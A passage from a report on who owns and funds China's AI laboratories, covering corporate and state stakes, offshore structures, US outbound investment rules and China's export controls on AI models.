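| Meituan | Yes, since May 2026 | – | 4.27% before listing | – |
| HongShan | Yes, size unknown | 3.81% before listing | Yes, size unknown | – |
| IDG Capital | Yes, size unknown | 2.80% before listing | – | – |
| Qiming | – | – | Yes, size unknown | Yes, size unknown |

A dash means that the filings and press reports behind the table mention no stake, which does not prove that none exists.

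The figure for Tencent's stake in MiniMax comes from Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), which put Alibaba's stake at 12.52% at the time. MiniMax has since issued more shares, so Tencent now owns closer to 2.1% if it has neither bought nor sold any.

Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, Tencent, IDG and HongShan, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. The article also cites a fundraising document, seen by Reuters, that lists Meituan, a food-delivery group, in a round of more than US$2 billion in May 2026. DIGITIMES reported that Z.ai's backers before its listing included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, the phone maker Xiaomi and Ant Group, a payments company partly owned by Alibaba. Tencent added to its stake in StepFun in a round of more than 5 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's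 *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (2026). The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* lists Tencent, Qiming and Shanghai government funds as investors but does not give the size of their stakes.

The 36% figure for Alibaba's stake in Moonshot predates later funding rounds, though it is often repeated as current. Tencent was already discussing a further round at a US$3 billion valuation in May 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba emerges as major backer of high-flying Chinese start-up Moonshot AI* (2024), and Moonshot has raised several billion dollars since. For example, five rounds that each sold a tenth of the company would have reduced 36% to about 21% if Alibaba bought nothing more. The number of rounds and how much Alibaba invested in them are not public, so its stake could be well above or below 21%.

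### Laboratories inside a parent company

Alibaba funds its Qwen team and ByteDance funds Seed, its model-building team, so neither team has to convince investors of its value. Each team's leaders answer to the parent company's management, which answers to the board. Investors who buy Alibaba shares because of Qwen get no separate vote on Qwen's budget.

Technology groups can spend far more on AI than the independent laboratories can raise. In February 2025 Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan (US$53 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, its own foundation models and the use of AI across its businesses, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's $53 Billion Bet on an AI and Cloud Expansion Windfall* (2025). By September 2026 Moonshot had raised a little over US$5.5 billion in total, about a tenth as much. The comparison overstates Qwen's funding advantage, because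 much of Alibaba's spending goes on data centres that also serve paying customers. ByteDance planned to add 380,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, 19 times as many as Moonshot reportedly uses from Alibaba.

A technology group can invest in other laboratories while building its own models. Baidu has financed young AI firms but concentrated on its own Ernie models, according to Fortune's *Alibaba leads financing round Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2024). Alibaba does both on a large scale, which creates a conflict when chips run short. Demand for Kimi K3 has strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and Alibaba has to decide how many of its chips to rent to Moonshot and how many to keep for Qwen. There is no public evidence that it has withheld chips from Moonshot.

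### Venture firms and the investors behind them

HongShan was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated. It has backed Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. IDG Capital is an investor in Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. 5Y Capital backs Moonshot. Monolith, a much younger firm, joined Moonshot's February 2024 funding round and later invested in DeepSeek.

Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. A firm manages each of its funds as a limited partnership and raises the money from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families. These limited partners get a share of the gains, usually about ten years after they sign up, and have no say over which laboratory gets the money.

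IDG's investment in MiniMax shows how much a listing can reveal about who is behind an investor. IDG held its shares through two British Virgin Islands companies, each owned by a different Cayman Islands fund. Senior IDG executives control the manager of both funds. The funds had more than 50 ultimate owners, mainly well-known overseas companies, pension funds and funds that invest in other funds. MiniMax disclosed this before its listing but did not name the owners, saying only that none held more than 30% of either fund.

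At that threshold, a foreign pension fund could supply a quarter of an IDG fund's money and stay anonymous, but its stake in the laboratory would be small. The larger of the two funds held 2.61% of MiniMax before the listing, so a quarter of that fund would have amounted to about 0.65% of MiniMax and carried no votes.

Other chains of control are longer. The one for HongShan's larger holding in MiniMax runs from a Cayman company through a fund, two layers of general partners and a further holding company to Neil Shen, who heads the firm. The limited partners, whose money is at risk, are unnamed. Another investor, XAM Holdings, had 5.07% of MiniMax before the listing, almost twice Tencent's share. Colm O'Connell owns the general partner at the end of its chain, and the limited partners are again unnamed.

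Private companies disclose less than listed ones, and a mainland registry entry may name only the first fund, not the investors behind it. Even a complete list of investors would partly reflect old decisions. A pension fund that stopped making new commitments to China years ago can still hold a small stake in MiniMax through a fund it joined before MiniMax existed. US restrictions on such investments are a separate matter from these older holdings.

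### Whether shared investors weaken competition

Tencent holds stakes in all five independent laboratories and Alibaba in three, which could create what economists call a common-ownership problem. An investor with stakes in two competing companies gains less when one takes customers from the other, and so has a reason to prefer that they compete less aggressively.

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax gives it little incentive to limit competition between the two companies. If Qwen takes US$100 of value from MiniMax, Alibaba gains that amount but loses about US$11 on its MiniMax shares, leaving it about US$89 better off. HongShan has a stronger incentive to limit competition because it has stakes in three laboratories and no models of its own. But it has little power to act on that incentive, since its shares carried only about 1% of the votes at MiniMax before the listing.

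MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, owns about 23% of the company, mostly in shares with ten votes each. Based on the August share counts, he holds about 69% of the votes on most matters, and Alibaba holds about 3.7%. On a few reserved matters each share carries one vote, but Alibaba's 11.36% stake is still far from a majority.

Minority investors may have influence beyond their votes. Alibaba's head of strategic investment, Chen Yingjie, is one of MiniMax's nine directors. Chen abstained when the board approved the cloud deal, but directors normally see a company's plans, and Alibaba makes competing models. Until MiniMax listed, its investors as a group also had special rights to information, to appoint directors and to demand their money back. Moonshot and StepFun are still private, and their investors probably have similar rights, as is usual in venture deals. A right to demand repayment can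 give a small shareholder real power when the company is short of cash.

Supplying computing gives a technology group more power over a laboratory than owning shares does. A person familiar with the 2024 deals told the Financial Times that start-ups relying on internet groups for money had less bargaining power over cloud prices. MiniMax has some protection, because it must compare Alibaba's prices with those of at least two other providers and its cloud deal with Alibaba needed the approval of independent shareholders. Moonshot has no public safeguards of this kind and has relied on Alibaba for both money and chips.

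Alibaba has not stopped Moonshot from dealing with Alibaba's competitors. Moonshot took money from Tencent and Meituan, and in September 2026 it was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, all of which sell cloud services. Those deals would cover hosting Kimi K3 for customers, so Moonshot might still depend on Alibaba's chips to train its next model.

No public evidence shows that shared shareholders have made the laboratories compete less, but dependence on one supplier for computing is a constraint, and for Moonshot it could be a serious one. Beijing can also undo such arrangements. In the regulatory crackdown that began in 2021, it pressed Alibaba to sell stakes in other internet companies.

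The prospectus for Moonshot's planned listing will have to disclose Alibaba's current stake. If that stake is 10% or more, Moonshot will also come under the Hong Kong rules that required MiniMax to publish its cloud bills.

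## State funds and state-owned companies as shareholders

Much of the money that Chinese venture firms manage now belongs to the state. According to figures from the data provider Zerone, cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026), state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A laboratory that raises money in China can hardly avoid state money altogether. It may come from a national fund, a city, a state-owned company or a venture firm with government limited partners, and the rights attached to it vary widely.

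### The National AI fund

China's industry and finance ministries set up the National AI fund in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The fund has 60.06 billion yuan to invest over 13 years. According to Zhang (2025), 60 billion of that came from a single limited partner, the third phase of the Big Fund for the chip industry. Fortune (2024) reported that the finance ministry has the largest stake in that phase, and that state banks and local governments' investment firms also hold stakes. A state bank can therefore have money in DeepSeek through the Big Fund and the National AI fund without appearing in DeepSeek's registry entry.

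Almost all of the AI fund's money comes from the Big Fund, so the newspapers that named different state funds as possible leaders of DeepSeek's first funding round may have been describing the same offer.

The fund's manager, Guozhi Investment, belongs to a Shanghai state-asset company, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. The state both supplies and manages the fund's money, unlike in DeepSeek's partnerships.

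The fund's stated aim is to "invest early, invest small", but its best-known deals were in businesses that were already highly valued. It has never published a list of its investments. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) identified about 16 from registry entries and press reports, with known payments of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund after 21 months. The largest known payment, 1.4 billion yuan, went to Kling AI, the video-model business of the short-video company Kuaishou, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). The fund received about 1.14% of Kling, which valued the business at some 123 billion yuan. DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan when the fund first invested.

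Sina also lists the fund as lead investor in a Moonshot round of more than US$3.5 billion, but does not report how much the fund invested. At Moonshot's October valuation of about US$50 billion, US$500 million would have bought only about 1%. The fund's rights at Moonshot are not public, but at DeepSeek it has voting rights and may sell its stake at any time.

One purpose of the fund is to attract other investors. Wei Wei, the industry ministry's head of science and technology, said the ministry would use it to develop investment by "social capital", the Chinese term for non-state money, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. The fund's 980 million yuan was about 2% of DeepSeek's first round, but other investors could take it as a sign that Beijing approved. Another purpose may be to help the chip industry. The Big Fund finances Chinese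 chipmakers, which gain customers when laboratories move away from Nvidia, though no published term of the fund's investments requires a laboratory to do so.

### City and district money in Z.ai

Local governments invest mainly through guidance funds, which the state uses to steer money into industries it wants to develop. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the capital committed to such funds over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan. Nearly a quarter of what the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

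Many guidance funds leave the choice of companies to outside managers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that three city funds invited managers to apply in July 2025, received 53 applications and picked 17, six of them for AI. The city funds planned to supply 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the combined 22.89 billion. The managers raise the rest and choose the investments. If a fund run by one of these managers bought 10% of a laboratory, the city's economic stake would be about 2%, and the manager would cast the votes.

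The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, has its own guidance fund, which also aims to use state money to attract more capital. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reports that the fund launched with 100 billion yuan (US$14 billion) and that the agency's chairman said it would bring in US$138 billion.

Z.ai's prospectus gives the most detailed public account of local state investment in a laboratory. Each stake below is the registered capital that the fund bought, as a share of the total just before the listing.

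| Fund | Where the money came from | Paid (million yuan) | Stake before listing | Who manages the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin (about two-thirds) | 950 | 3.9% | Private manager |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | 2.1% | Haidian district |
| Zhuhai Huafa | City of Zhuhai | 500 | 2.1% | City of Zhuhai |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | 2.1% | Private manager |
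| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | 1.2% | Unclear |
| Beijing AI fund | City of Beijing | 200 | 1.2% | Unclear |
| Social Security Zhongguancun | National pension fund (98%) | At least 200 | At least 1.4% | Legend Capital, a venture firm |

The first five put in 2.75 billion yuan, or 63%, of the 4.38 billion that Z.ai raised in its last round before listing. Together, all seven supplied well over a third of everything it raised before the listing. State money was a large part of Z.ai's funding, and a far larger part than it was of DeepSeek's.

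The two principal subsidiaries in the prospectus suggest that some of these governments wanted Z.ai to set up companies in their districts. Z.ai set up a Tianjin company in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount that the Tianjin district's fund invested that December. A month earlier it had set up a Beijing subsidiary with 300 million, the same amount that the Daxing fund invested. The prospectus does not connect the figures, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Local funds commonly require a company to set up locally, or a fund manager to invest some of the money there, because the district wants jobs and tax revenue. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to stop creating funds to lure companies.

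The funds may also have wanted a profit, and so far they have a large one on paper. Investors in the last round paid about HK$67 a share. Z.ai's value of HK$185 billion on 1 December is equivalent to about HK$420 a share, or six times as much, if it has issued few new shares since listing. But Chinese law bars pre-listing shareholders from selling for 12 months after the listing, so the local funds could not sell at the peak in June and must wait until January 2027.

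Before Z.ai listed, its investors had special rights like those of MiniMax's investors, and they also approved the annual budget. Their right to demand repayment ended before Z.ai applied to list, and their other special rights ended at the listing. The local funds now have ordinary voting rights. A group of eight shareholders, led by the founders, holds 30.2% of the votes and has agreed to vote together.

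Announcements of local investment can overstate what a laboratory receives. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that two Pudong state investors were putting in 1 billion yuan. Zhipu's prospectus records only 500 million yuan from the Pudong fund. The rest may have been due later or not invested in the parent company's shares.

### Tracing state money into Moonshot and StepFun

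WireScreen, which sells ownership records, traces shareholders back through funds to whoever supplied the money, multiplying the stakes at each step. For instance, Wuqing district supplied 66.4% of a fund that owned 3.9% of Z.ai, so its indirect stake was 2.6%.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) applied this method to Moonshot's Beijing company in August. None of the 13 direct shareholders was a government body, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies behind them, which together held 18.1%. The national pension fund held 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, the central agency that holds the state's company shares 1.3% and the city of Yangzhou 1%. State-linked insurers held another 1.8%. WireScreen lists the stakes of state enterprises (4.5%) and guidance funds (3.6%) separately and leaves them out of the total, probably to avoid counting the same money twice.

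The 18.1% covers only the state's share of Moonshot's Chinese operating company. Much of the foreign and venture money went into the Cayman Islands parent, so the state's share of the whole group could be much smaller. The figure is also a poor guide to the state's voting power, because most of the 18 bodies are investors in funds run by others, and the founder, Yang Zhilin, directly holds 51.8% of the Beijing company.

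Estimates also depend on what counts as a state holding. WireScreen estimates that government bodies own 4.9% of Z.ai, but the seven funds in the table above held just under 13% after the listing. The stakes of the Haidian, Zhuhai and Daxing funds alone add up to 4.9%, and governments manage at least two of those three funds. WireScreen may therefore have left out funds that the state finances but does not manage.

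Moonshot's newer state investors have been named, but the amounts they invested are not known. In the state-owned China Daily, Cheng (2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*) named the telecoms company China Mobile, the Beijing AI fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group. The Beijing fund has also invested in Z.ai, a competitor of Moonshot.

StepFun has similar backers in Shanghai. City investment vehicles, Pudong Venture Capital and the state insurer China Life joined its round of more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026, according to WireScreen. Their stakes are unknown. Pudong Venture Capital was also one of the two investors named in the Z.ai announcement, so it too has backed rival laboratories.

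### State-owned companies and financial institutions

A state-owned company may want to use a laboratory's models as well as profit from its shares. China Mobile has a 26-billion-yuan fund for companies in its supply chain, and about 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, quantum technology or robotics, according to Sina. One quantum-computing company in the fund was already supplying China Mobile's cloud business, and began joint research with China Mobile after the investment.

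Moonshot could follow the same course. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that China Mobile might build Kimi into its telecoms services, which would give Moonshot hundreds of millions of potential users and a steadier supply of computing power. Neither company has published terms for such an arrangement.

China Mobile's 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek came without votes, so being state-owned was not enough to get them.

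Banks, brokers and insurers are more likely to invest for the return. State banks invest in the Big Fund. The broker CITIC Securities also earns fees for preparing DeepSeek's listing. China Life needs investments that grow so that it can pay its policyholders. A government could still pressure any of these institutions, since it appoints their leaders, but no public evidence suggests that the institutions have tried to direct a laboratory's research.

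### Special management shares

In the investments described so far, the state gets roughly the rights its money or bargaining power could secure. A special management share, or golden share, gives a state investor more rights than its stake would normally carry. The investor takes a very small stake, often 1%, and the company's charter grants it a board seat or veto rights.

The best-known case is ByteDance. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main company in Beijing, and appointed one of its three directors. The director, Wu Shugang, had worked for the CAC, China's internet regulator. One of the three state bodies was the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC had set up with the finance ministry. The Financial Times later reported that the arrangement gave the state's director a say over content on ByteDance's Chinese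 platforms. ByteDance's subsidiary TikTok said the investment was needed for Chinese media licences and did not affect business outside China.

A vehicle of the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. In both cases the company distributes news and video to the public. The stakes are in subsidiaries, so they would not appear in a list of the parent company's shareholders.

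No public record shows that any of the five independent laboratories has a special management share. By Sina's count, the internet regulator's fund has backed six developers of large models, and none of the five is among them. Z.ai's prospectus is fairly strong evidence that it has no such share, because investors' special rights ended when the company listed. MiniMax would also have had to disclose such an arrangement, even in a subsidiary. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, whose charters are not widely available. The National AI fund has a small voting stake in DeepSeek that resembles a special management share, except that the reported terms include no board seat or veto.

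If regulators come to treat chatbots as a source of news, they may ask the developers for the kind of stake they obtained in ByteDance.

### Research on the state as a venture capitalist

State investment in Chinese start-ups was common well before the present AI boom. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2019) described government bodies and state-owned companies as significant direct investors in many of them. The data firm PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with state-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to a Fortune article summarised in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). These deal counts do not show what fraction of AI start-ups have a state investor.

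Evidence on the effects of state investment is mixed. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government and private venture funds. The government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose companies that looked weaker before the investment but improved afterwards. Private funds tended to invest after the government had done so. This pattern is consistent with state investment acting as a signal to private funds, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the money from officials' skill at spotting companies that were about to improve.

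*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) gives firmer evidence of how private firms see the state. In this experiment, Chinese fund managers rated invented investor profiles that varied at random. Their ratings were used to match them with real investors, so they had a reason to answer honestly. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Further evidence pointed to political interference in decisions as the main reason. These managers ran funds, not laboratories, but Liang's insistence on keeping nearly all of DeepSeek's votes suggests a similar worry.

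State investors may also want returns sooner than their official terms imply. Wang found that guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years but usually work to much shorter horizons. She attributed this to how they delegate decisions to regional governments and private managers. A laboratory with such a backer may face pressure to list early rather than political instructions.

The state also supports AI in ways other than holding shares. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists subsidised computing and state-backed laboratories among them, and it attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private companies.

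### From state shareholder to state control

State investors are so common that finding one is only weak evidence of state control. Suppose, for illustration, that all start-ups the state controls have a state investor, as do 80% of those it does not control. If the estimated chance of state control was 20% before checking a start-up's shareholders, finding a state investor would raise it only to about 24%. The result will be similar whenever most start-ups have state money.

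Beijing can also influence companies through regulation, so the absence of a state shareholder is not reassuring. In April 2018, three years before the state took its 1% of ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to close its popular joke app Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised more content reviewers and a bigger role for the Communist Party inside the company. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour and had the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps removed from app stores.

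AI laboratories depend on regulators in the same way. A company must complete a filing with the CAC before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Z.ai's prospectus says that investors valued the company more highly partly because its chatbot was among the first to complete this filing. Because a regulator can delay a laboratory's products, it has leverage over the laboratory regardless of who owns it.

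Party organisations are another channel of influence. Chinese company law requires private companies to let party members organise, and the party's own rules call for a branch wherever there are at least three members. In a state-owned company, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal job is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and it cannot legally overrule the board. The committee's actual influence in a private company probably varies with the company and its founder.

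Little is known about the party organisations inside the five laboratories. WireScreen counted seven party members on a February 2025 list of 52 leading people in Chinese AI. Most of the seven were officials or heads of state laboratories, and only one was a chief executive. This is weak evidence about party branches, because a company can have one without its chief executive being a member.

Shares can still add to the state's power over a company. A director hears about plans beforehand and can object in private, whereas a regulator usually learns of a decision after the company has made it. The state already had ample power over ByteDance when it took a board seat there, so officials presumably thought the seat was worth having. Some state investors reportedly stayed out of DeepSeek's second funding round because it offered them no voting rights.

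The 18 government bodies that together own 18.1% of Moonshot may not want the same things from it. A pension fund wants returns, and Yangzhou and Shenzhen have no obvious reason to share the same aims for the company. The Communist Party could order all of them to act together, but if it could do that, it could also put pressure on Yang Zhilin directly, so their shares would add little to its power.

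The terms of an investment are better evidence of control than its size. A right to approve the budget, or a promise to keep a subsidiary in a particular district, can limit a company's choices even if the investor holds few shares. Customers can also influence a company. Losing its government contracts would probably hurt Z.ai more than a vote against it by any of its local funds.

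## Foreign capital, offshore holding companies and stock listings

For about two decades, much of the venture money in Chinese technology came from American pension funds and endowments, according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. The US and Chinese governments now both restrict this investment. The US government worries that American money and expertise will strengthen Chinese AI, while the Chinese government worries that Americans will acquire Chinese technology.

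### How foreign money reached a laboratory

Chinese law keeps foreign owners out of some industries, including parts of telecoms and the media, and currency controls make it slow to take money out of a mainland company. Founders got round both problems by putting a foreign company at the top. In a red-chip structure, a company incorporated abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, holds a Chinese business so that foreigners can invest in it. Money from an American pension fund would typically travel like this:

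1. The pension fund becomes a limited partner in a venture fund, whose manager chooses the investments.
2. The venture fund buys preferred shares in a Cayman Islands company that the laboratory's founders set up.
3. The Cayman company passes the money to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which owns a subsidiary on the mainland.
4. The mainland subsidiary runs the laboratory itself or controls another Chinese company that does.

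MiniMax controls its business through shares all the way down. In its prospectus, MiniMax described its six main operating subsidiaries as wholly owned.

The alternative is a variable interest entity (VIE), a Chinese company that an offshore parent controls by contract instead of by owning its shares. Global Sources' *Moonshot AI Plans to Unwind Offshore Structure Ahead of IPO* describes the usual chain, in which the offshore parent's Hong Kong arm has contracts with a mainland company. The founders legally own the mainland company, but they typically agree to pay its profits to the parent's side as service fees, transfer their voting rights, pledge their shares as security and grant an option to buy them. The foreign investors therefore own shares in a company whose main asset is a set of contracts. If the founders broke the contracts, the investors might have to ask a Chinese court to enforce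 an arrangement designed to get around a Chinese rule.

A VIE also makes registry entries misleading. Moonshot had one, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. That would explain why Yang Zhilin directly held 51.8% of Moonshot's Beijing company in August 2026, even though outside investors had put billions of dollars into the group. His stake would be a formal holding, and the profits would belong to the shareholders of the Cayman parent. But Moonshot was already reorganising by August, so the entry may instead reflect an incomplete restructuring.

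Offshore parents are normal in Chinese technology. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are all Cayman Islands companies, as The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* points out. The state-owned groups China Mobile and CNOOC, an oil producer, also listed in Hong Kong through offshore companies, according to The Straits Times' *China clamps down on key route to Hong Kong IPOs*. Investors like the structure because it allows shares with extra votes and lets them sell their stakes without needing permission from China's currency regulator to take the proceeds out of China.

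### What Washington bans

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers Americans who buy shares in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI, make them loans that can be converted into shares, or form joint ventures with them. Investors must work out for themselves whether the rule bans a deal, requires them to report it or does neither, because the Treasury does not review deals case by case.

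US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies depend mainly on how many arithmetic operations a company used to train a model. American investors must report a deal if the company has trained a model with more than 10²³ operations, and may not make the deal if the model took more than 10²⁵. The ban starts at 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The ban also covers developers of AI meant for military use or mass surveillance, regardless of how much computing they use.

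A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of parameters it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Based on that model alone, an American fund could legally have bought shares in DeepSeek in early 2025 if it told the Treasury, although DeepSeek was not selling any. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese models trained with the most computing had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026, which puts their developers over the limit for American investment.

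The exceptions are wide. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists investments in publicly traded securities among them, so an American can buy Z.ai or MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange regardless of what models the laboratory has trained. Limited partners can also put up to US$2 million into a foreign venture fund, or more if the fund gives them certain contractual assurances. The Treasury allows these investments because it wants to stop those that bring "intangible benefits" as well as money. A venture capitalist can offer a laboratory advice, introductions and recruits, while an index fund that buys shares from another investor offers none of these, and its money goes to the seller. The purchase can still help the laboratory indirectly by pushing up its share price, which makes later fundraising cheaper.

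Enforcement has been light so far. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications across all the technologies covered in the first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It announced its first penalty on 7 October 2026, fining Amidi US$200,000. Amidi is the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, whose Chinese fund had put about US$90,000 into a Shanghai robotics company without reporting it. The fine was more than twice the investment, which should get investors' attention. But nobody has counted the deals that investors dropped because of the rule, so its effect is hard to judge.

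Congress has since put the programme into law. President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) on 18 December 2025, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations under it, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Treasury's draft, published on 26 October 2026, would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in developers of any "super intelligence system", its new name for an AI system. The term is broad enough to include robots and apps that extend another company's model, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the existing rule stays in force until the Treasury finishes the new one.

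The draft would bar American investors from private funding rounds at all five independent laboratories. It would keep the exception that lets them buy publicly traded securities, unless they get rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. It would also add an exemption for underwriters, the banks that briefly buy a company's new shares to resell them. The Straits Times reports that Goldman Sachs and Bank of America are both working on Moonshot's listing, which this exemption would make easier.

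### Beijing's guidance on American investors

By late April 2026 the NDRC and other Chinese agencies had told several private technology companies to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg's sources. One source said Moonshot had received the guidance, and another said StepFun had received similar instructions.

According to the same report, regulators did not want ByteDance to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without government approval. Reuters relayed the story, then corrected its wording to say that regulators had "decided on" these limits but had not necessarily "told" ByteDance. ByteDance receives no money when one shareholder sells to another, so the limits affect who owns the company rather than how much it can spend.

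No agency has published the guidance, and neither the NDRC nor the companies responded to questions about it. It is unclear from the reports whether Beijing would treat a Hong Kong venture fund as American if a third of its money came from American endowments. Some dollar investors are not American at all, such as funds from Singapore or the Gulf. In May, people familiar with Moonshot's plans said that the dollar funds invested in Moonshot could keep their investments, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The guidance therefore seems to have been aimed at new American money rather than existing holdings.

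### Meta's purchase of Manus

Bloomberg's sources traced the guidance to a single deal involving Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as analysing shares or drafting sales pitches. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025, and in April their company raised US$75 million at a valuation of US$500 million, in a round led by the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. The US Treasury began investigating whether Benchmark had broken the outbound rule. In July the company moved its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. In December Meta agreed to buy it for about US$2 billion, four times its April valuation.

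The founders had by then dissolved the original Chinese company and replaced it with a Cayman and Singapore structure, according to *The Manus Decision* (2026) by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. The NDRC, which runs China's security review of foreign investment, claimed authority over the deal anyway. It looked at where the engineers had developed the technology and how the rights to it had left China. On 27 April 2026 the review office announced that it had blocked the purchase, the first prohibition it had disclosed, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). It ordered the parties to undo the deal.

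According to Morgan Lewis, Beijing used a security review instead of export controls because China's list of controlled technologies had no entry for large language models or AI agents. The security review covers "important information technology" in general, and it can unwind a deal that has already closed.

How well China can enforce an order against a company in Singapore depends on the ties its owners still have to China, including personal ones. The Financial Times reported in March that Manus's two co-founders could not leave China while the investigation continued. An order would be much harder to enforce if the founder had no family in China and the buyer had no business there.

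The case also matters to investors who want only a small stake. A foreign investment can fall under the security review if it gives the investor "material influence" over a company's staff, finances, technology or operations, even without control. Venture funds commonly ask for a board seat and a veto over some decisions, and these rights might count as material influence.

Morgan Lewis argues that the two countries' rules now reinforce each other. American investors pressed Chinese founders to leave China so that the outbound rule would not apply, and Beijing objected to their leaving. Beijing's claim over Manus then gives the Treasury a reason to treat relocated companies as Chinese. This prediction rests on one case, but the two countries' rules do create opposing incentives. The Treasury's draft would exempt some deals in which an American buys out all the Chinese holders, which is the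 kind of deal Beijing blocked.

### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed filling the gap in the export list by adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. ChinaTalk interprets the draft to mean that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule for models trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy.

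No released Chinese model meets the computing test. Four have more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is the least predictable, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often differ.

The announcement immediately required companies to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, until the new catalogue is in force. Exporting includes selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or making a change that gives a foreigner ownership or actual control of it. ChinaTalk reads this last provision as making a general rule out of the Manus case. Under the final catalogue, a similar takeover would need an export licence, even if the company moved to Singapore first. An ordinary minority investment should not require registration, because it leaves the same person in control.

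Exame (2026), citing the commerce ministry's explanation, reports that giving foreign customers access to a covered model through a programming interface, a website or a software subscription does not count as an export. The customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. Installing a covered model on computers abroad does count, although some cases could get an automatic licence. Material already in the public domain is exempt, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it.

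Moonshot would run into difficulty with its next model. It has discussed hosting deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and it would have to send them the weights to run an unreleased model on their servers. If licences were slow, Moonshot could still sell access from its own servers, but it would need more chips.

Early signs suggest that Beijing does not want to stop exports. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, including the steps for open-sourcing their models and licensing them abroad, according to a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The post described a registration and named no models or destination countries, though The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called it an approval.

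Taken together, the two governments' rules leave an American investor with these options:

| Route | US rule in force | US draft of October 2026 | Chinese limit |
|---|---|---|---|
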